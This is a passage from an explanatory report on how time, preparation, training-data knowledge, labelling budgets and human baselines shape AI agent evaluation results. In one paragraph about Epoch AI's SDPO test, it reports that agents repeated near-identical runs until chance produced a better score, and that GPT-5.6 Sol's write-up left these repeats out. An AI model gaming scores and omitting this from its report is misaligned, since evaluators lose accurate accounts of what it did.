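| Reading the code or the literature | Whoever does the task | Counted for agents, which read during the run; inconsistent for people |
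| Material from earlier runs or projects | Whoever did the earlier work | Listed as part of the task, without its cost |
| A person's years in the field | The person and past employers | Mentioned as experience, not counted as time |

Most of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked omit even the run's time and token limits, so it is unsurprising that reports rarely include the time and compute used for preparation.

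Training is the hardest form of preparation to see from outside. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares some AI systems to a high school student whose teachers taught to the test. An independent project, *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, openly did this with a small model, Qwen3-14B, training it for 495 steps to improve one particular training program, with the results of real experiments as the reward. If someone then tested that model on the same program for an hour, the reported time would not include any of this training. The research group Epoch AI tries to avoid the problem in a benchmark on learning to play games by preferring obscure games, which models are less likely to know from training.

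Harness tuning matters most when engineers do it on the tested tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR researchers developed their harnesses on a separate set of tasks to avoid fitting them to the test. They still gave two OpenAI models a different harness from the rest because those models seemed to struggle with tools. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers publish scores for coding agents with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools behind them. Bespoke Labs tested the effect of the harness on five of its tasks by running two models for 12 hours in each of three harnesses. The average scores differed slightly and the order of the two models stayed the same, but a test on five tasks could easily miss a moderate effect.

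Some preparation is already done when an agent receives its task. In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues give agents the datasets, the scoring software and working baseline code from each paper. An agent that enters a public speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, starts from code that people have already optimized. This preparation does not favour one agent over another, because every agent gets the same materials, but it matters when someone compares an agent's 24 hours with the time a research group needed for the whole project.

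### A hint that replaces hours

Bespoke Labs measured the value of one form of preparation, a one-sentence hint that condensed what agents had learned during long AutoResearchExam runs. It gave the hint to an agent, let the agent work for 200 turns, and compared the result with the first 200 turns of the same model's long run, which had no hint.

| Average reward on hidden tests, 22 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
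|---|---|---|
| 200 turns, no hint | 0.441 | 0.403 |
| 200 turns with the hint | 0.547 | 0.447 |
| Full long run, no hint | 0.592 | 0.449 |

For Opus 5, the rest of the long run added 0.151 to the reward, and the hint alone added 0.106, or 70% as much. For Muse Spark 1.3, the rest of the long run added 0.046 and the hint alone added 0.044. Once the agents knew what to try, 200 turns were enough to achieve most of the gain. Most of the long run's extra hours therefore seem to have gone into finding an approach that works, rather than carrying it out. The remaining 0.045 for Opus 5 may come from gradual refinement or from discoveries that did not fit into the one-sentence hint.

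The 96% figure for Muse Spark 1.3 is less striking than it looks, because the model's long run added so little. Most of its runs kept improving late in the day, but those improvements must have been small on average.

Two features of the experiment could exaggerate the effect. The 200 turns without a hint come from the start of a 24-hour run, when an agent may explore more and polish less because it has plenty of time left. Also, if the hints for Muse Spark 1.3 drew on runs by stronger models, they may contain ideas that Muse Spark would never have found on its own.

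Unequal preparation can also reverse a ranking. Opus 5 leads by 0.038 when neither agent has a hint and by 0.100 when both do. But suppose that only Muse Spark 1.3 had the hint. It would then come out slightly ahead:

0.447 − 0.441 = (0.403 − 0.441) + (0.447 − 0.403) = −0.038 + 0.044

The first bracket compares the models with equal preparation, and the second measures how much the hint helps. Both agents had 200 turns, so an evaluator who checked only the number of turns would think the test was fair.

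The hint takes seconds to read but took far longer to produce, since even a single 24-hour run on each of the 22 tasks would total 528 hours. The next agent can get the same kind of information from published solutions, forum posts and the logs of earlier runs without repeating the work. In a laboratory, a sentence naming the right catalyst could save far more time, because each failed experiment it prevents might have taken days.

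### Knowing the answer already

A model's training data can also contain the hint. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test that Epoch AI built around a recent paper introducing Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI scored each agent by the share of SDPO's improvement that its method achieved.

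On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35%, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains that the task did not allow, the share fell to 15%. The full report (Owen, 2026) puts Claude Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Both agents used part of their computing time to repeat nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention these repeats.

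Before Epoch AI finished its report, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both did better than the older models. Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, during which it searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

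Astra started with the result of a human research project, and no budget includes the months spent on that project. A leaderboard would show Astra well above GPT-5.6 Sol, but that gap would not show that Astra is better at inventing methods. Astra may also be the better researcher, but this test cannot separate the effect of its ability from that of its prior knowledge.

To separate the two within a single model, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but the agent still did not match the paper's results. In AutoResearchExam, by contrast, a one-sentence hint gave agents most of the benefit of a long run. One likely reason is that Bespoke Labs took its hints from solutions that agents had already built, while people developed SDPO, which may be harder to get running.

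Evaluators can guard against this kind of preparation by choosing problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends, but the protection does not last long. Epoch AI's task stopped being a clean test of invention for the newest models after it was built but before it was published.

### Contractors and maintainers

People also come to tasks with preparation, which affects every benchmark that rates tasks by human working time. Kwa and colleagues asked outside contractors to fix issues in one of METR's code repositories and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. Maintainers then graded the solutions, giving a 1 to work that was ready to use without changes.

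| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue (the contractor had a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

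The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and two of their four solutions still had flaws. METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, but they lacked context. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer remembers similar bugs, knows where to look in the code, and knows whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

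So the first issue in the table takes five minutes for someone who already knows the code and 81 minutes for someone who has to learn it.

 A time horizon inherits that choice. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting this model to an agent's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The agent therefore has an even chance of success when t equals h. If every human time were ten times shorter, the fitted horizon would be too, even though the agent had done the same work.

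OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in that study. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster on every task, the same results would give a horizon of 6 to 22 minutes. This range is only illustrative, because METR's test tasks need little context by design. On the four issues, contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code than a constant multiple. If the extra time stayed near 80 minutes, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor only about 17% longer. Four issues are too few to establish which pattern is right, and larger jobs may well require deeper knowledge of the code.

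The 2024 AI models in the experiment succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. In about 30 runs, none of them completed the task of writing comments in ten files. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that a time horizon corresponds better to the work of someone new to a project than to that of an experienced employee.

Errors in human times distort trends more when they vary with the length of the task. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Compared with contractors' times, these estimates were too low mainly for the easiest issues. Since older models solve mostly easy issues, their horizons came out too short, and progress since then looked faster than it was. Kwa and colleagues give this as a likely reason that horizons doubled about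 every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified but every 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

The same proportional error in a task's estimated length can also matter more at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Mistaking a 30-minute task for a 5-hour one therefore changes the expected difficulty much more than mistaking a 3-minute task for a 30-minute one.

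Human completion times for the longest tasks are often estimated, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that this is more common for METR's long tasks than for its short ones. Whoever makes the estimate has to assume how well the person doing the task would already know the project. This assumption is becoming more important because METR's latest update adds tasks far longer than those in the original set (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

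### Giving preparation its own budget

An evaluator can also measure preparation. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into two stages. In the first, an agent has three hours to build a test that ranks AI models in coding, office work and reasoning. It may spend $100 on its own thinking and another $100 on trying out questions. It must then freeze the test, including at least 100 questions, the grading programs and the weights. In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues run the frozen test on 13 models under a separate $120 budget.

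A good test ranks the models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks. Grok 4.7 built the best test by this measure, and it was also the cheapest to run. The test ordered about 75% of model pairs correctly, out of a possible 91% because the benchmarks sometimes disagree with each other.

Separate budgets show where an agent has shifted costs from one stage to the other. The test that Claude Fable 5 built was so expensive to run that the $120 ran out before all 13 models had finished. With a single combined score, this could have looked like a failure to design good questions. The frozen second stage also shows whether preparation carries over to new material. Claude Fable 5.1 came closest of all the agents to matching the scores of the benchmarks it could see, but came fourth on the hidden ones.

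Even this design leaves some preparation uncounted. Zhang and colleagues compared the agents with a simple alternative, a random sample of 120 public questions from sources people had chosen. On the same models, only four of the eight agents beat it at ordering pairs. The sample took little effort to draw, but people had already done much of the work by writing and selecting the questions. Each agent also had only one attempt, so a second round could change the order.

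The two stages have different economics, because someone builds a test once and may run it many times. If preparation costs F, each use costs v and there are n uses, then

cost per use = F / n + v

At the full budgets, a test costs $200 to build and $120 to run on the 13 models. The total is $320 for a single use, or $140 per use over ten uses.

### A specialized system against a prompt

Suppose a company spends six months building a system to design enzymes, with its own database, a trained scoring model and a tuned harness. An evaluator gives a general model a one-page prompt. Both then work for eight hours, and the specialized system wins. Should the six months of preparation count against the specialized system?

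A buyer would have good reason not to count the time spent building the system, because it already exists and delivers results in eight hours. A chemist's years at university aren't counted as part of a working day either. The general model was also prepared in advance, since its developer spent far more on training than the company spent on its system, and may have included similar tasks.

The answer changes if the company claims that its system is the better researcher or its method is superior. Its engineers may have spent the six months discovering which approaches work, as systems did during the long runs in AutoResearchExam, and the system may now be applying those discoveries. The eight-hour result would then measure the engineers' research as well as the system's.

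The months should therefore count, but as a separate budget and not as part of the eight hours. For a buyer, that budget belongs in the price. With invented numbers, suppose the system cost $300,000 to build and $50 per enzyme to run, while the general model reaches the same quality for $200 per enzyme after many more attempts. The specialized system becomes cheaper once

n > F / (v_general − v_special) = 300,000 / (200 − 50) = 2,000 enzymes

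A company that needs 10,000 enzymes should build it. If the system becomes obsolete after 500, each enzyme will have cost $650.

The same formula justifies counting all of the specialized system's development but not all of the general model's training. That training serves millions of unrelated tasks, so each enzyme's share is tiny. This reasoning fails if the developer trained the model specifically for enzyme design or for the benchmark. The evaluator should treat such training as preparation, in the same way as the company's six months.

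To test a claim about the method, the evaluator would have to let the general model prepare as well. The evaluator could give it the same database and a budget to build its own tools on practice problems, then freeze both systems and test them on new enzymes, much as in EvalResearchBench. Matching six months of engineering would usually be too expensive. Without that match, the evaluator can report that a system with six months of preparation beat a model with a prompt, but cannot say how much of the gap comes from the method.

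In laboratory science, some of that preparation may be impossible to share. A general model can read a database, but it cannot use a validated assay or a stock of cell lines without access to the laboratory that owns them. The company may also have measured thousands of enzymes in the six months before the eight-hour run, and limiting measurements during the run would not remove that advantage.

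## Labelling and measurement budgets

The enzyme company's measurements are one kind of label. A label is a true answer from outside the system, such as an expert's annotation of a medical scan or a laboratory test result. A labelling budget caps the number of labels a system may obtain.

Labels are a separate resource because an agent cannot produce them by thinking. An agent with ten times as many tokens may choose better experiments and learn more from each result. But if two explanations fit every measurement so far, only another measurement can show which is right. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, expect physical experiments to become the bottleneck in discovery as reasoning gets cheaper, because laboratory tests still cost as much and take as long as before. In software, an agent can often measure a program's speed in seconds at almost no cost, so it usually runs out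 of time or tokens before it runs out of measurements.

### Choosing what to label

In active learning, the system chooses which examples to have labelled. It typically fits a model to the labels it has, picks the unlabelled example that should be most informative, obtains its label and refits the model. Lewis and Gale showed that this can reduce the labelling needed to classify texts, according to the short history in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026).

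Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) tested a small active learner on 124 tables of software-engineering data, some with more than 100,000 rows. With fewer than 100 labels, the learner found options that were 85% to 95% as good as the reference optimum. They do not expect the result to carry over to tasks such as vision or speech.

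The best way to choose examples depends on the number of labels available. According to *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026), choosing typical examples works best at small budgets, spreading the choices over the whole range works best at intermediate budgets, and choosing the examples the model is least sure about works best at large budgets. Choosing by uncertainty likely works less well at small budgets because a model with very few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* also cites work in which a method that did well at one label budget did worse than random choice at another. The methods' score curves cross as the number of labels increases, just as score curves can cross as the number of hours increases.

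A larger budget can change the ranking of some methods but not others. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compared language models with other optimizers on 48 standard test problems and raised the budget from 50 steps to 100. The language model gpt-oss-120b scored lowest at both budgets on the study's coverage measure, with 12% at 50 steps and 17% at 100. Centaur scored higher than CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method, at 50 steps (48% to 41%) but slightly lower at 100 (64% to 66%).

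A fair comparison must count every label, including those a system uses in an early stage. In *Better Together, in the Right Order* (2026), all tools get the same number of labels. One combined method uses 10 of its 20 labels in a conventional optimizer and the other 10 in a language-model stage. Label and compute budgets are also linked. *nnActive* (2025), a study of medical image annotation, found that requesting labels in batches half as large roughly doubled the compute needed, because the system has to retrain twice as often.

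Labels help only if the system uses them. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) randomly shuffled the results among the experiments before showing them to language-model agents. The agents did just as well as with the true results, so they must have been relying on what they already knew, and more labels would not have helped. The models are now old, but evaluators could run the same check on current agents before interpreting scores that stay flat as the label budget grows.

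### Sixty noisy measurements

Real measurements are noisy, so an agent also has to decide whether to test a new candidate or repeat an earlier test. If one reading has a typical error of σ, the average of n readings has an error of σ/√n. Taking four readings instead of one therefore halves the error, but the three repeats could have been used to test new candidates.

Karim and Keon tested this choice in a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidates and a budget of 60 measurements, each with an error of about 7%. In one version, the candidates are variants of a real protein, GB1, with scrambled names so that a model cannot answer from memory. At the end the agent nominates one candidate, and the best possible candidate has a value of 8.76.

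| Results on GB1 | Share of measurements spent on repeats | True value of the nominated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 4.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Simple scripted rule | 1% | 6.09 |

The scripted rule tries small changes to its best candidate so far. Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after seeing which setting worked best, an advantage the models did not have. Even so, agents used the same budget of 60 measurements very differently. DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates. When Karim and Keon gave the weakest two models a list of untried candidates, the models' nominations closed most of the gap with the scripted rule's. The better list probably helped these two models more than many extra measurements would have.

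Repeat measurements were sometimes useful. On an artificial set of candidates, the best scripted rules used about a quarter to a third of their measurements on repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often nominated a candidate it had measured once, whose good reading was sometimes due to chance. The models in these tests had no tools, so agents that can write their own analysis programs may do better.

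### Six laboratory campaigns

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) presents a benchmark built around labelling budgets, with six campaigns based on published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. In each campaign, the agent orders a fixed number of measurements per round, sees the results and then plans the next round.

| Campaign | Rounds × measurements per round | Candidates | Share the agent can measure | Runs passed, out of 30 |
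|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease: enzymes that cut DNA | 4 × 96 | 20,000 | 1.9% | 8 |
| Biosensor: proteins that detect lead but not zinc | 3 × 10 | 677 | 4.4% | 7 |
| Oxygen evolution: metal-oxide catalysts | 4 × 48 | 3,419 | 5.6% | 13 |
| Suzuki: conditions for a chemical reaction | 4 × 48 | 2,764 | 6.9% | 12 |
| Propylene: catalysts that make propylene from carbon dioxide | 3 × 20 | 736 | 8.2% | 6 |
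| Coercivity: magnetic alloys | 4 × 16 | 604 | 10.6% | 5 |

The share of candidates that an agent can measure is a weak indicator of difficulty. Agents could measure a larger share in the coercivity campaign than in any other, but they passed it least often, partly because the good alloys lie in two separate regions and 9 of the 30 runs never reached the second.

A run has to meet two conditions. The discovery condition requires the agent to have found enough good candidates among those it measured. In the biosensor campaign, for example, at least 21 of its 30 measurements must be hits. The learning condition tests a prediction program that the agent delivers at the end. The program ranks candidates that the agent could not measure, and its score is

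NDCG@k = (1 / Z) × Σ max(yᵢ − τ, 0) / log₂(i + 1), summed over the top k places

Here yᵢ is the true value of the candidate in place i, τ is a baseline below which a candidate adds nothing to the score, and Z scales the result so that a perfect ranking scores 1. Dividing by log₂(i + 1) gives more weight to the top places. The required score is between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the campaign.

Wen and Liu tested ten combinations of model and harness, with three runs on each campaign.

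| Model | Discovery condition met, out of 18 | Learning condition met, out of 18 | Both met | Cost of 18 runs | Hours for 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 15 | 13 (72%) | $190 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 16 | 12 (67%) | $173 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 | 11 | 8 (44%) | $52 | 5.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 9 | 9 | 7 (39%) | $45 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 6 | 5 (28%) | $7 | 6.3 |
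| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 11 | 2 (11%) | $8 | 2.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7 | 9 | 2 (11%) | $26 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7 | 2 | 1 (6%) | $22 | 18.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 6 | 1 | 1 (6%) | $28 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $8 | 1.5 |

All ten systems had the same number of measurements, so the differences in their results come from how well they chose and interpreted those measurements. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are too close to rank, since they differ by one run in 18. GPT-5.6 Luna would rank far ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 if only discovery were scored, but behind it if only learning were scored. In the nuclease campaign, one of Sonnet's runs found 195 hits when it needed 190, but many were near-copies, so the hits covered only 142 distinct families when the condition requires 175.

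Agents ran out of measurements long before they ran out of time. Every run had an eight-hour limit and completed all its rounds. The slowest set of three runs took 419 minutes in total, so no single run can have reached the limit. A longer limit would have changed nothing unless agents had paced themselves by it, but more measurements might well have helped. In the biosensor campaign, successful runs averaged 70% hits in the first round, while unsuccessful runs reached that rate only in the last. Claude Opus 5.5 met the learning condition in all three of its runs there but found only 16, 19 and 17 hits. A fourth round of ten measurements at a 70% hit rate would have added seven hits and taken all three runs past 21. The labelling budget censored those runs, although the 70% rate is an average over many agents, and Opus might not have matched it.

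The stated budgets also leave out some labels that the agent is given at the start. In the nuclease campaign, the agent starts with 2,088 measured variants and can then order 384 more. Wen and Liu fitted a model to the starting variants alone, and it scored 0.342 on the learning condition. Random ranking scored 0.129, and the passing score was 0.42. Every agent gets these starting measurements, and they supply much of the knowledge needed to pass.

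Results in five of the campaigns come from published records, and in the sixth from a computer model, so agents get them almost at once, while a real laboratory might take days over each round. Wen and Liu plan to add a live laboratory, which will not have enough capacity to give every agent a full measurement budget. They propose giving full budgets first to the agents most likely to pass, dividing what is left among the others, and using a statistical model to estimate how those others would have done with a full budget. That would save measurements, but an agent's score would depend partly on the model's assumptions.

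### Queries needed for the same result

An evaluator can compare systems by their scores at the same labelling budget or by the number of labels they need to reach the same score. The second comparison is often more useful to a laboratory, which can convert the number of labels directly into cost and time.

In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons on simulated experiments. Their system proposes several explanations for the data so far, then chooses an experiment for which they predict different results, so the outcome rules some of them out. A system that only tries to improve its predictions may keep measuring where all the explanations agree.

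LLM-AutoSciLab was tested on three sets of problems: finding altered laws of physics, finding the equation for the speed of an enzyme reaction, and working out which genes switch others on or off. Each experiment is one query to the simulator. With the same number of queries, LLM-AutoSciLab found the correct form of 68% of the physical laws, while the best rival found 25%. It recovered 31% of the gene networks exactly, compared with 7% for the best rival. On the enzyme problems, the strongest rival, Bayesian experimental design, solved more of the easy problems (78% against 56%) but none of the hard ones, of which LLM-AutoSciLab solved 43%.

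Kabra and colleagues then plotted recovery against the number of queries and worked out how many more queries rival methods needed to match LLM-AutoSciLab.

| Problems | Queries needed by the strongest rivals that choose their own experiments |
|---|---|
| Physical laws | 2.6 to 3.1 times as many |
| Enzyme reactions | 2.3 to 2.5 times as many |
| Gene networks | 3.9 to 4.6 times as many |

Language models without the rest of the system needed 5 to 14 times as many queries as LLM-AutoSciLab. These ratios are rough, and some of the reported numbers conflict. The curves for physical laws and gene networks show that the second-best method had still not caught up, even with five times as many queries, which is inconsistent with the table. The starting budget for the enzyme problems is given as 20 queries in one place and 60 in another. LLM-AutoSciLab needs fewer queries in all the reported results,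 but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The main experiments also had no measurement noise. When Kabra and colleagues added a moderate amount, exact recovery of the gene networks fell sharply. A laboratory would have to repeat some measurements, so its savings could be smaller.

An evaluator can deduct points for each experiment instead of capping the number. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) does this in a simulated search for a new material, where the first 15 experiments carry no penalty and each further one lowers the score. Among agents that could write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. With a fixed penalty per experiment, Gemini loses points for about 124 more experiments than GPT-5.4. If its material were 10 points better, a figure invented here for illustration, Gemini would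 score higher only if the penalty were below 10 / 124, or about 0.08 points per experiment. The size of the penalty therefore decides the ranking, just as a cap would. The penalty should be much lower in a benchmark for cheap computer simulations than in one for clinical samples.

### Five labels that reverse a ranking

Even a few labels can change which method is best. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, asked 13 agents the same multiple-choice questions and compared ways of settling on one answer. Many of the agents shared an underlying model and tended to make the same mistakes. Berti-Equille's method needs no labels, and one version counts all the agents built on the same model as roughly one vote, so that a large group of similar agents cannot outvote the rest.

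On 160 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, this version was right 72% of the time, while a simple majority vote was right 62% of the time. Someone with no labels would therefore choose Berti-Equille's method over a majority vote.

The alternative is to label k questions, see which agent gets the most right, and use only that agent from then on. This approach began to outperform the label-free method at k = 5 on MMLU and at k = 20 on ARC, a set of school science questions. With 20 labels on MMLU, the chosen agent was right about 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the label-free method.

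Five labelled questions are usually enough to identify a good agent, though not reliably the best one, because the agents differ so much in accuracy. On MMLU, four of them were right 76% to 83% of the time, and six were right less than half the time. If the agents were about equally good, a five-question test would mostly measure luck.

The benefit also depends on what the labels are used for. When Berti-Equille used 10 MMLU labels to adjust a setting in another version of the label-free method, accuracy was 67%, compared with 71% when a fixed rule chose the setting without labels. Adjusting it with labels beat the fixed rule only from about 40 labels. A study that reports only the number of labels therefore omits important information. The example shows that having no labels and having almost none can lead to opposite recommendations, although it involved small models answering exam questions,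 and a label in laboratory science may cost far more.

### Correctness feedback is a label

An agent also receives a label whenever the evaluator tells it whether its answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback by comparing their runs with and without it. The table shows how much the share of solved tasks rose after the first submission.

| Benchmark | Gain when told if the answer was right (points) | Gain when not told (points) |
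|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents solved about 24% of the questions on the first attempt in both conditions. They eventually solved about 50% with feedback and about 33% without it. The agents had no tools on this benchmark, so they had no other way to check an answer. On the software tasks, they could run their own tests, which gave them some of the information that feedback would have provided.

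Feedback helps even if it says nothing about what is wrong, because it tells the agent to keep trying. An agent that knows its answer is wrong can move on to its second or tenth idea instead of repeating the first. If each new idea has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 13, this is 49%. An agent that is right one time in twenty could therefore solve almost half the questions if someone checked 13 of its answers to each.

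A score earned with feedback measures how often the agent can find the right answer when something can check its attempts, not how often it would be right if it had to commit to one answer to an open question. The runs without feedback do not quite measure the latter either, because any correct submission earns credit.

Both kinds of score can be useful. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where a checker already exists, as with running code or formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Agents in AutoResearchExam get similar feedback from validation scores, since a real project would also have validation data. In a laboratory, checking thirteen attempts at each of 100 problems could take 1,300 experiments, so an evaluator should count every checked submission against the labelling budget.

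### When time and labels both run out

Suppose that an agent needs d days per round, including its own thinking and the laboratory work, and orders b measurements each time. With a limit of T days and B measurements,

completed rounds = the smaller of T / d and B / b, rounded down

In this invented example, both systems order 10 measurements per round. System A needs two days per round, and system B needs four because it does a long analysis between rounds.

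| Limits | Rounds completed by A | Rounds completed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days, 30 measurements | 3 | 2 |
| 16 days, 30 measurements | 3 | 3 |
| 8 days, 60 measurements | 4 | 2 |
| 16 days, 60 measurements | 6 | 4 |

Under the original limits, A runs out of measurements after six days, while B runs out of time with 10 measurements left. Neither benefits from doubling only the limit it did not reach. An evaluator who tested only longer time limits would see B improve but not A, and might conclude that A had reached the limit of its ability. But A can complete twice as many rounds when both limits double.

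With limits of 6 days and 30 measurements, A would run out of both after three rounds. Doubling only one limit would not allow a fourth round, so separate experiments on time and measurements would each show a plateau. The evaluator would have to raise both limits together to find out whether A could do better.

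## Comparing AI systems with human experts

Developers often judge an agent's score on a long task by comparing it with a human expert's. Experts start more slowly than agents and cost far more per hour, but they have tended to keep improving for longer. The choice of budget can therefore determine whether the agent or the expert scores higher.

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, made this pattern well known. It has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a GPU program faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and compared them with agents built on the models of the time.

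| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents scored four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | People were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high as agents |

The two-hour comparison probably flatters the agents. The experts had planned for eight hours, and many were presumably still reading the code after two.

### How eight-hour attempts add up to 32 hours

METR built the longer time budgets for human experts by combining separate attempts and counting only the best one, a method called best-of-k. No expert spent 32 hours on a single attempt. If each attempt lasts eight hours, a 32-hour budget covers k = 4 attempts.

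An evaluator with n attempts on a task can calculate the average result for every possible group of k. With the scores sorted from the lowest, s₁, to the highest, sₙ, the average best score is

E_k = Σ sᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed over i from k to n

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of groups in which attempt i is the best. Suppose four experts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average score is 0.4, but if we take the higher score from each possible pair, the average is 0.6. The score rises because only the better attempt in each pair counts, even though no one worked longer or learned more.

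A 32-hour project by one expert differs from four separate eight-hour attempts by different experts. If it takes two hours to understand the task, the four experts together spend eight hours on this and 24 on the work itself, while the single expert has 30 hours for the work. The single expert can also build on the first day's results. But four experts bring four sets of ideas, and one person may spend all 32 hours on a bad one. For agents, separate attempts add less variety because every copy runs on the same model, but they still help when one run gets stuck and another doesn't.

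The 32-hour result therefore compares four people with a group of agents, with no communication within either group. People might have had a larger or smaller lead in a continuous project, and RE-Bench cannot show which.

### Papers and competitions

OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) asks agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch, and it gave people longer continuous attempts than RE-Bench did. On three of the papers, the model o1 led at first, but its score soon levelled off, and researchers who had or were working towards a doctorate overtook it after about a day. After 48 hours of work, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. People overtook the model later than in RE-Bench, perhaps because reproducing a paper requires writing more code before any of it earns points.

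MLE-bench (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) has a much looser human comparison. Its agents work for 24 hours, while entrants in the original Kaggle competitions had weeks or months. GLM 5.2 beat 69% of human entries in 24 hours, but Kaggle does not record how long anyone worked, and those entries may have taken anywhere from a single evening to hundreds of hours.

Besides time, entrants and agents differed in feedback and prior knowledge. Entrants could submit repeatedly and see their scores on part of the test data, which is a form of labelling budget. The agents in MLE-bench could check only whether their file had a valid format. But agents have knowledge that the entrants lacked, since their training data may include winning solutions and methods that appeared after the competition. A medal on MLE-bench therefore means that the agent's result would have placed well in that competition,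 not that the agent matched what a person does in a day.

### Eight-hour and 40-hour thresholds

Developers now report human comparisons in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes AI research tasks that an agent passes if it beats the score a person reached after a stated time, such as 8 or 40 hours.

Suppose that a person scores 0.30 after 8 hours and 0.50 after 40, and an agent scores 0.46. The agent passes the 8-hour threshold and fails the 40-hour one, as would an agent that scored 0.31. An evaluator who had the whole human score curve could instead read off the time at which a person reaches the agent's score:

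equivalent human time = s_H⁻¹(s_A(x))

Here s_A(x) is the agent's score with budget x, and s_H⁻¹ converts a score into the human time needed to reach it. If the human curve is a straight line between the two measured points, a score of 0.46 corresponds to about 34 hours and a score of 0.31 to about 10 hours.

A threshold based on human working time does not require the agent to work for as long as the person. A 40-hour threshold can apply to an agent that worked for three hours or to one that ran for a week on 32 GPUs. "Better than a 40-hour human result" describes quality, and readers also need the agent's own time and compute budget to judge efficiency.

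### Hours, money or experiments

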